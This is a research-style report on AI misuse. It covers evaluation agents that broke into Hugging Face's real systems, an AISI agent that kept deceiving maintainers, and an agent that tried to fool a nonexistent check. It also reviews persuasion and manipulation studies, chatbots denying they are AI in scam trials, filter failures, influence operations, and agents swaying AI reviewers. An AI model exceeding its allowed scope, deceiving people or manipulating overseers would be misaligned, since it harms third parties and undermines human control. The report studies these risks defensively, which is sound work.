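Both readings are partly right. The tests explain how the agents could reach real targets and why some of them thought this was permitted, but not why agents continued when they had good reason to think it wasn't. The evidence that agents deceive people without being told to is still incomplete, because the agents that most clearly knew their target was real, at Hugging Face, rarely tried to deceive people. The clearest deception came from an agent at AISI, which persistently deceived people but may have believed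 they were fictional.

Experiments could help show how much the set-up explains this behaviour. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary results, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the scaffold and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products, which suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. AISI could run a similar test in a closed copy of its own challenge, with simulated maintainers and tasks that agents can solve. It could tell some agents plainly that the maintainers are outsiders. If those agents still lied to the maintainers, the set-up would do little to explain the lying.

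The companies' disclosures are unlikely to have been a stunt to advertise powerful models, though some commentators suspected this, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Hugging Face reported its break-in first, and AISI, which has no model to sell, had to admit mistakes of its own.

### Lessons for evaluators

AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access and is building controls that limit which outside systems an agent can reach. It is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test. It will also check that tasks can be solved in the intended way, and design each test assuming that a capable model may try to exceed its limits. Its review of earlier tests had covered about 40,000 transcripts when iTnews reported on the incident.

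Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less like a real attack, as on Zero Energy. Simulated outsiders could restore some of the realism, but Mythos 5's mistakes suggest that a model that often meets convincing simulations may come to treat real systems as simulated too. Clear instructions about which systems are in scope would help, and Anthropic thinks they might have prevented its own incidents. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test, which raises the separate question of whether such evaluations need ethical review.

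### What the incidents imply for misuse

Unlike the attacks on simulated networks, the break-in at Hugging Face was a successful attack on a real company with its own security staff. The agents found new flaws and combined them into a long attack without a malicious person directing them. A criminal could simply tell the same agents to attack, so they would not need to exceed their instructions. They would also waste less effort than the agents at Hugging Face, which tried to fool a check that did not exist.

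But the public doesn't have access to those agents. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them and gave some far more computation than its products allow, and most of the attack ran on a model it has since locked away. The incident therefore doesn't show that a small group of criminals with an ordinary subscription could do the same. It also isn't good evidence that agents can attack stealthily, since these crashed a service and Hugging Face caught them within days.

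OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked much of this behaviour. That is plausible for accidents, since OpenAI's experiment found a hundredfold reduction in how often a model strays when nobody wants it to. But the experiment did not test malicious users, who would write different instructions and try to get around the filters. OpenAI also expects many outside models, including open ones that are not subject to such safeguards, to reach comparable abilities soon. In its technical report, it tells companies to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as a credible near-term threat.

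## Experiments on how AI persuades people and wins their trust

The Mythos 5 agent failed to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code, but that was only one person, and a wary expert. Experiments with thousands of volunteers give a better idea of how people in general respond to a persuasive AI. However, most of these experiments consist of a single conversation lasting a few minutes, while a romance scam takes weeks.

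### Political persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants in the treatment groups rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

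A conversation with the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points, and one with xAI's Grok-3 moved them by about 9. Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment a month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during election campaigns, in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. In late summer 2024, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The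 pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later. It also reports a double-digit effect in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Opinions probably move further when people are undecided, which would explain why the effect was so small in a contest between two very familiar candidates.

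Although the chatbots could make participants feel warmer towards a candidate, they seldom changed how people planned to vote, Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have put them on their guard, but they had also agreed to the conversation. Outside an experiment, most people would close the chat, and Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

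Skilled humans may no longer have an advantage over AI in such conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 paper, compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, four of them world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Facts mattered more than personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different instructions to find out what made them persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that political campaigners favour did worse than the first instruction, including "moral reframing", which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values.

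Across the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the number of claims, so this figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between instructions. The election study by Lin and colleagues supports the link, though, because a chatbot became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

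Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average. The models received the participant's initial opinion and reasons and, in some versions, nine personal details such as age and party. A fraudster learns much more in a month of daily conversation, so the result does not rule out that intimate knowledge helps.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions emphasised information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

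The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make up information was no more persuasive than one told to use facts. But nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes, and a listener cannot properly weigh evidence when almost a third of it is wrong, even though an argument full of evidence looks like rational persuasion.

How a model was trained mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore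 do little to keep persuasive AI away from people who want to misuse it.

This result also shows that developers can train models to persuade, even though persuasion is harder to check automatically than code. They need a large set of conversations with measured outcomes, and Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000. The same method increased the persuasiveness of the leading commercial models by less than a point on average.

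### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Neither political study was designed to separate manipulation from honest argument. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so in nine experiments using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as steering them towards a risky investment, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same covert goal but no assigned techniques, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read information cards, which also favoured one side. The experiments therefore measure how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does, which is a harder comparison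 than the political studies used.

Participants could then act on their final view. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then could ask to see an adviser or stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask for advice or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

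The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's combined counts for all three countries. A belief was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. It "flipped" if someone who disagreed crossed the midpoint.

| Domain | Outcome | Information cards | Covert goal alone | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
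| Public policy | Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| | Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| | Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
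| | Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| | Bought trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effect in finance, where it flipped the choices of almost two-thirds of the people who had preferred the other fund. It also made people more willing to stake their bonus. In public policy, it changed beliefs and won more signatures, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the model told to manipulate flipped more beliefs than the cards did. The model given only a covert goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs, and neither model changed what people did.

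People's behaviour generally changed less than their beliefs. This matters for fraud, because a fraudster gains nothing from changing a victim's beliefs until the victim acts on them.

The differences between domains may be due as much to the test's design as to people's resistance to persuasion. The health cards, which participants believed were reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, so the model faced a stronger baseline. Participants also found the model repetitive and poorly informed on health, perhaps because its safeguards made it cautious on medical subjects. In finance, people could ask the model questions that a card couldn't answer, and some may have changed their minds because they understood the funds better.

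Results also differed by country. In the policy experiments, Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their beliefs and to donate. Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less than the others on policy and health, but were more likely to take the actions offered. They also differed from both other groups on most of the finance measures. Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, compared with 5 of 12 between Britain and America.

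This does not show that AI influences Indians more or less than other people. The country comparisons combined participants who talked to the model with those who only read cards, and the policies and some of the funds differed between countries. Indian participants might also have been more willing to donate regardless of what they read. Akbulut and colleagues are still right that results from one country don't reliably predict results in another.

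### Why more manipulation did not bring more success

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues checked the model's replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. The model used at least one in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given a covert goal but not told to manipulate.

The version told to manipulate did so in more than three times as many replies as the other version. But it flipped 49% of opposing beliefs, compared with 46% for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all three domains, explicit instructions to manipulate produced a significantly larger effect in only 3 of 12 comparisons, none of them in public policy.

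One reason is that a simple count of cues adds together techniques that help and techniques that backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations were weak evidence, however, because the researchers did not correct for how many correlations they tested.

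The correlations also don't show what caused what. A model might turn to fear because the other person is already resisting, in which case fear would correlate with failure even if it helped somewhat. And the ordinary arguments may have accounted for most of the persuasion in both versions, as the findings of Hackenburg and colleagues would suggest.

The count of manipulative cues is rough. Akbulut and colleagues used an AI model to identify them, and it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones. Developers therefore can't judge how much influence a model has by counting its manipulative phrases, but they can still use the count to estimate process harm, which doesn't depend on whether the manipulation succeeds.

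### Inside the romance-baiting compounds

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In this slower kind of persuasion, a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking.

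Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five people who had been scammed. Most of the insiders had been low-level workers, but 30 had held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Workers described finding potential victims, following scripts to win their trust, and handing them to senior staff, who took the money. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

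All 34 syndicate insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. A few groups were testing systems that let one worker hold several conversations at once. But nobody reported a scam in which an agent handled the whole trust-building stage, and insiders expected people to keep control of the final stage, where a mistake could waste weeks of work. The attackers in Anthropic's reports similarly kept the most important decisions for themselves.

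The main obstacle to automation was cost. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a commercial model. This qualifies the argument that agents will make patient fraud cheap, at least for syndicates that use trafficked labour. Cost has probably become less of an obstacle since then, because by July 2026 AISI could run the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro for about a cent per million tokens. Syndicates told their workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, but surveillance would be less of a concern if they ran the model on their own computers. Cheaper agents would put more people at risk, since the interviews confirmed that workers drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

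### A week of conversation with an agent

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an agent could build trust itself. The researchers told participants that they would spend a week getting to know two people by text message, but one of the two was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An ethics board had approved the deception. The agent's scaffold summarised each day's conversation so that the agent could refer back to it later, and made its messages look as if a person had typed them. Participants agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day.

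On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human persuaded 18%. Participants also reported more overall trust in the agent (p = 0.007), with the clearest difference in emotional trust. The agent's higher scores on two narrower measures, reliability and trust in online communication, were not statistically significant. Participants sent the agent 70 to 80% of their messages. Several praised it as a good listener, and one called the conversation "almost addictive".

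The trial was small, with 22 participants left after 10 of the original 32 withdrew. About ten people complied with the agent's request and four with the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant but give no p-value. Because every participant received both requests, significance depends on how many people complied with both. By a standard exact test, the result passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the agent.

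The requests also differed, with the agent recommending a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred one app to the other. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, not practised fraudsters. The trial is good evidence that an agent can keep up a false friendship for a week, but weak evidence that it is better at this than a professional criminal.

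The agent succeeded despite its mistakes. It once forgot a participant's name and sometimes introduced itself again, but people accepted ordinary excuses. When some asked whether it was an AI, it said no and they believed it. Errors may be less damaging in a long deception than in a long intrusion, because an excuse will not make a computer accept a wrong password.

### Why the filters missed the scam

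The researchers also tested whether existing safeguards would stop such an agent. They instructed three commercial models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to pose as a human, then asked each one directly whether it was an AI, using five questions repeated 20 times each. None of the responses disclosed that the model was an AI.

Gressel and colleagues then ran three moderation filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, and experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for realism. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%, but none of these flags correctly identified a scam. All were false alarms, and in one case the OpenAI tool mistook affectionate teasing for harassment.

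Llama Guard did much better on other frauds. It flagged 97.6% of conversations in which a scammer posing as a tax official demanded money, and 75.6% of those involving fake overpayments for goods. Such scams contain threats or suspicious requests that a filter can recognise in a single message. The OpenAI and Google tools missed these scams too, because their makers designed them mainly to detect abusive language.

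A romance-baiting conversation shows few signs of a scam before the request for money. A friend would also ask about someone's day, remember their mother's illness and share a hope for the future. No single message reveals the harmful purpose, and the request may come later from a different person on another service. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign similarly hid their purpose by dividing their attack into jobs that each looked legitimate.

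Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. This should work better than checking each message, but it would still work poorly in the first weeks, when a scam may be indistinguishable from a real friendship. Their test covered only tools that developers can add to their own products. It did not cover monitoring by a company of its customers' accounts, which might reveal one customer conducting hundreds of similar courtships at once.

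### From a few minutes to several months

The experiments with thousands of participants were brief, and the week-long one had only 22. Ethics boards would not let researchers take people's savings, so the studies tested persuasion on opinions, small bonuses and installing a free app. The 46% who installed the app had agreed in advance to talk to a stranger every day, and they risked almost nothing by installing it. Far fewer people would send that stranger their savings, but a scam can be profitable even if it very rarely succeeds.

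It is also unclear how persuasion builds up over repeated conversations. If 40% of an effect survives each month, as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and each new conversation adds as much as the first, the effect of monthly conversations would level off at about 1.7 times that of the first. But people might tire of the subject, or daily contact might move them much further. The political results are a poor guide here because participants in the week-long trial seem to have valued attention and sympathy more than information.

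Suspicion may offer some protection against AI persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Knowing that the speaker is an AI may matter less. Waldron describes another study in which an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought the arguments came from a human expert, which suggests that the arguments persuaded people, not the AI's authority.

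At the end of the romance-baiting trial, the researchers told participants that one of their two partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attributed this largely to hindsight, since scam victims also tend to recognise the warning signs only afterwards. But it may also mean that people notice the signs and need only a reason to take them seriously. A bank could provide that reason by warning customers before they send money to someone they have never met, although the trial did not test whether such a warning would work.

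## Manipulation campaigns observed and simulated

An influence operation is a campaign to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Its operators must first find an audience and hold its attention, whereas people in persuasion experiments have already agreed to talk to a stranger. As with cyber attacks, most of the evidence about real operations comes from AI companies that banned the accounts involved. That evidence sometimes includes how many people saw the content, but seldom whether it changed anyone's mind.

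### What an agent adds to cheap text

Any chatbot can write a thousand political comments, but they achieve little by themselves because readers ignore accounts with no history and platforms look for accounts that post similar text at similar times. An agent can also run the campaign. It can keep a file on each fake person it plays, so that their home town and opinions stay the same for months. It can keep one on each target too, and in March bring up a worry the target mentioned in January. It can try several versions of a message and write more like the one that drew the most replies. Several agents can also share a plan, so that one makes a claim and the others agree with it hours later in different voices.

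*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, coordinates towards shared goals while varying its tone and content, adapts to people's reactions in real time, needs minimal human oversight and can work across platforms. One of the paper's main concerns is fabricated consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others hold it, which is sensible only if those others think independently. If one operator controls forty of the fifty accounts in a discussion, readers will count that operator's opinion forty times.

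Parts of long-horizon AI manipulation existed by 2025. Candid.Technology summarises an Anthropic report on a commercial service that used Claude to run fake political personas in at least four campaigns. The service kept a record of each persona's attributes and past interactions, and instructed the personas to reply with humour or sarcasm if anyone accused them of being bots.

### How much of the swarm argument is forecast

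Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe the harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms recommend and moderate content. Some of their evidence comes from events that have already been observed. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

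The rest is forecast, including one operator directing thousands of personas, swarms running millions of small tests on their audiences, and agents developing their own norms and division of labour. The last forecast is more plausible because the agents that broke into Hugging Face divided up work without a human organiser, though their task was technical.

The forecast about testing is harder to accept, because tests need a large audience. If 1% of readers reply to one version of a message and 1.2% to another, an operator would need about 43,000 views of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Few of the fake accounts that companies have exposed reach that many people. Agents could learn faster from private conversations, because a reply gives them more information than a click.

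In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They divide AI-enabled operations into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a set of fake personas with distinct identities.
3. Agents adapt messages and targets to the response, with less supervision.
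4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work.

A study of Africa predicts that operations combining people and AI will come before autonomous ones, because people supply local knowledge, credibility and access to established accounts. Models' weakness in many African languages may hold attackers back, but it also makes automated moderation worse, and attackers can hire local speakers.

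### Operations that companies have exposed

AI companies often rate influence operations on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 2 means that content appeared on several platforms without reaching real communities, and Category 4 means that it reached the mainstream media. The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. OpenAI's *Threat Intel Report* (2024) rated five operations, none above Category 2.

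The table covers later cases from OpenAI (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and Anthropic's September 2026 report. The automation levels are inferred from the companies' descriptions; the companies did not assign them.

| Operation | What AI did | Level | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Newstop Africa", Russian | Presented news videos | 1 | 172 followers on X; 87 to 63,300 views per TikTok video |
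| Content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Wrote and translated posts | 1 | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch |
| International Burke Institute, a fake think tank run from Russia | Wrote promotional posts | 1 | Few views per post; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on most Telegram channels; low Category 3 |
| Articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", likely Russian | Wrote articles and posts about Africa | 1 | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page; articles on African news sites; low Category 4 |
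| Radio station in the Central African Republic, Russian-run | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | 1 | Daily FM broadcasts, listeners not counted; Category 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites, run by a French agency | Rewrote news and fed it to the sites automatically | 2 | Little visible engagement with most of 8,913 articles; Category 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia, run by a Turkish company | Built and ran tools for about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 | Only the operator's own figures; Category 2 |

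The Rybar case is close to a natural experiment. One prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least viewed from one with 827. OpenAI concluded that an account's follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Anthropic similarly found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content.

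OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes two more successful campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. OpenAI rated them 4 and 5, and they were the first it had reported as high-impact, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven authors to place almost 100 articles and used ChatGPT to revise English text. One invented author had a column in a small Florida newspaper.

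The Russian operation set up a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), these employees, rather than an AI model, seem to have produced much of the published material. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that stories planted in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than fake social media accounts did. The operations with the highest ratings therefore depended heavily on human work and on audiences that others had built.

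These cases may make AI-run operations look weaker than they are, because Anthropic shut down several before they could build an audience, and AI companies can't see others. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described "cyber special operations" that used locally run models, at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the operation went ahead without it. The operation still relied on hundreds of staff, so it was far from autonomous.

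The exposed operations were also easier to recognise than some descriptions suggest, such as the claim in NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* that AI-generated content and behaviour are indistinguishable from authentic human activity. The 70 fake news sites were recognisable because they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

There is little public evidence of AI-run manipulation in the US midterm elections of November 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes the closest case, in which China-linked accounts joined American debates about AI. They posed as US residents and Chinese immigrants, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They focused on AI policy rather than the vote, and did not reach a significant real audience. Companies often report operations months after stopping them,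 so it is too early to conclude that nobody tried to influence the midterms.

### The GoLaxy documents

Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which Vanderbilt University (2025) has been releasing in stages, describe something closer to a swarm. According to Lawfare, the nearly 400 pages describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. If the system also adjusts its messages to people's reactions without much supervision, it would belong on the third level.

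A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) reports that the company has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan and seems to follow Beijing's security priorities, though no one has publicly confirmed that the government directly controls it. According to a Nextgov/FCW story reposted by ThreatBeat, Vanderbilt researchers Goldstein and Benson studied the files and found that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 sitting members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

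The profiles are good evidence that GoLaxy was interested in influential Americans, but they do not show that it contacted or persuaded them. The documents are weaker evidence of how well the system works, because a company describing its own product has reason to exaggerate. The operators of the Malaysian platform called it "military-grade", but Anthropic found no sign that it reached real communities. It is not known how many people GoLaxy's campaigns reached or how much of the work its staff still did.

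### Moltbook and the problem of attribution

The number of accounts on a platform can greatly overstate the number of independent participants. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, had about 1.5 million agent accounts, but they belonged to only about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each.

An agent account also doesn't show whether the agent chose its own words or its owner told it what to write. So neither a striking post on Moltbook nor a large network of fake accounts elsewhere is good evidence that agents acted on their own. Moltbook also provides no evidence about whether agents can manipulate people, because the number of accounts per owner doesn't show whether the posts changed what anyone believed or did.

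### Agents that influence other agents

Researchers can study influence among agents without deceiving any people. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) describes experiments in which one agent sought another's approval for something that the rules gave grounds to reject, such as computer code with a security flaw. Across three such settings, telling the first agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, telling it to persuade honestly raised it by 19, and telling it to use threats raised it by 6. Some of the gain came from extra attempts, because an agent told to influence the second agent could keep trying after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision.

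In another setting, two agents worked on the same research problem and shared a forum. One tried to talk the other into an unproductive line of research, which made the other 21 points more likely to change direction. In a pilot, more agents changed their positions as the number of turns rose from 8 to 64. The main experiment capped conversations at 16 turns because much shorter ones understated the influence, while longer ones cost more and the effect levelled off.

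Long conversations may not wear people down as they did these agents. Developers train models to be helpful and to act on the text they are given, and each extra turn adds more of the persuader's text. The agents in these tests also had to stay in the conversation, whereas a person can leave, take time to think or ask a friend, and may become more suspicious the longer a stranger insists. But people can also grow attached to someone over time, as participants in the seven-day trial described earlier seem to have done.

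A model's change of position may also be weaker evidence of persuasion than a person's. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models changed their stated views on controversial subjects and kept the new view through eight unrelated questions. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of trials without any persuasive tactic, more often than with any of the five tactics tested. Much of the apparent persuasion in such a model may therefore be instability. Jeong and colleagues also found that a persuasive exchange on an unrelated subject made agents spend 56% longer on a later web research task. However, how easily an agent changed its stated views did not reliably predict how much its behaviour changed.

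The results apply more directly where agents supervise other agents. In Smith and colleagues' tests, honest persuasion had its largest effect on approvals of flawed code. At AISI, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code that an agent promoted with fake identities, but an AI reviewer might have accepted it.

### Scarce attention and rare successes

There is good evidence that most propaganda fails. During Russia's operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-enabled campaigns that mass-produce poor content and get minimal engagement. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

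On this view, manipulation campaigns have always been limited by people's attention and trust, not by the supply of text. People can follow only so many sources and already trust some more than others, so a thousand new personas mostly compete with each other for the same few readers.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues reply that the 2016 operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a measure of opinions or turnout could miss. They add that some operators may welcome exposure, since people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones. This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a campaign would count as a success whether it stayed hidden or was exposed.

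A stronger reply is that some kinds of manipulation need very few successes. A fraudster who talks to 10,000 people and takes $5,000 from each of ten earns $50,000. By contrast, a campaign to overturn a one-point lead among a million voters must get more than 5,000 people to switch sides.

OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a partly automated scam of this kind, probably run from Cambodia. Advertisements for a fake dating service led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff and automated tools continued the conversation on Telegram, and a "mentor" then pressed each man for larger and larger payments. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify those figures but judged that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. People still handled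 the final requests for money, as in the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied.

Political pressure can also work on a small scale. Anthropic found an operator who had cloned a real activist's account and used it to hold live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Even one contact revealing a name could do serious harm. Harassment can succeed by driving one journalist out of public life, and files like GoLaxy's would help an operator choose whom to target.

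Audience size is therefore a reasonable measure of mass propaganda but a poor one for fraud and targeted pressure. Victims' losses are a better measure of fraud, and banks and police have records of some of them.

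## What AI companies restrict, and whether it works

Many of the attackers, fraudsters and propagandists described so far were customers of AI companies, so those companies had the first chance to stop them. Before releasing a model, a company decides whether the model's abilities call for special safeguards. After release, the company also has to decide which requests the model will answer, and for whom.

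### Which cyber capabilities trigger safeguards

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the precautions each requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2025, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

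OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. The other is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. The second is close to a definition of a long-horizon attack agent.

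OpenAI's models moved up these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI linked the growing risk to models' ability to work longer on their own, and began planning as if each new model might reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

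In expert-led tests, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser and turned an ordinary user's access to a hardened operating system into full control. These results are directly relevant to the first condition. OpenAI's announcement describes no test of the second, a complete attack on a defended organisation. The released version later took over AISI's Zero Energy network, but that network had no security team defending it.

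Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds, none of them for cyber capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns systems that could automate the work of top research teams. Once a model can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers show that no user could cause a catastrophe with it, including through a cyber attack. Skill at hacking doesn't trigger that recommendation. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe risks and deals with other concerns elsewhere, including in its rules for users.

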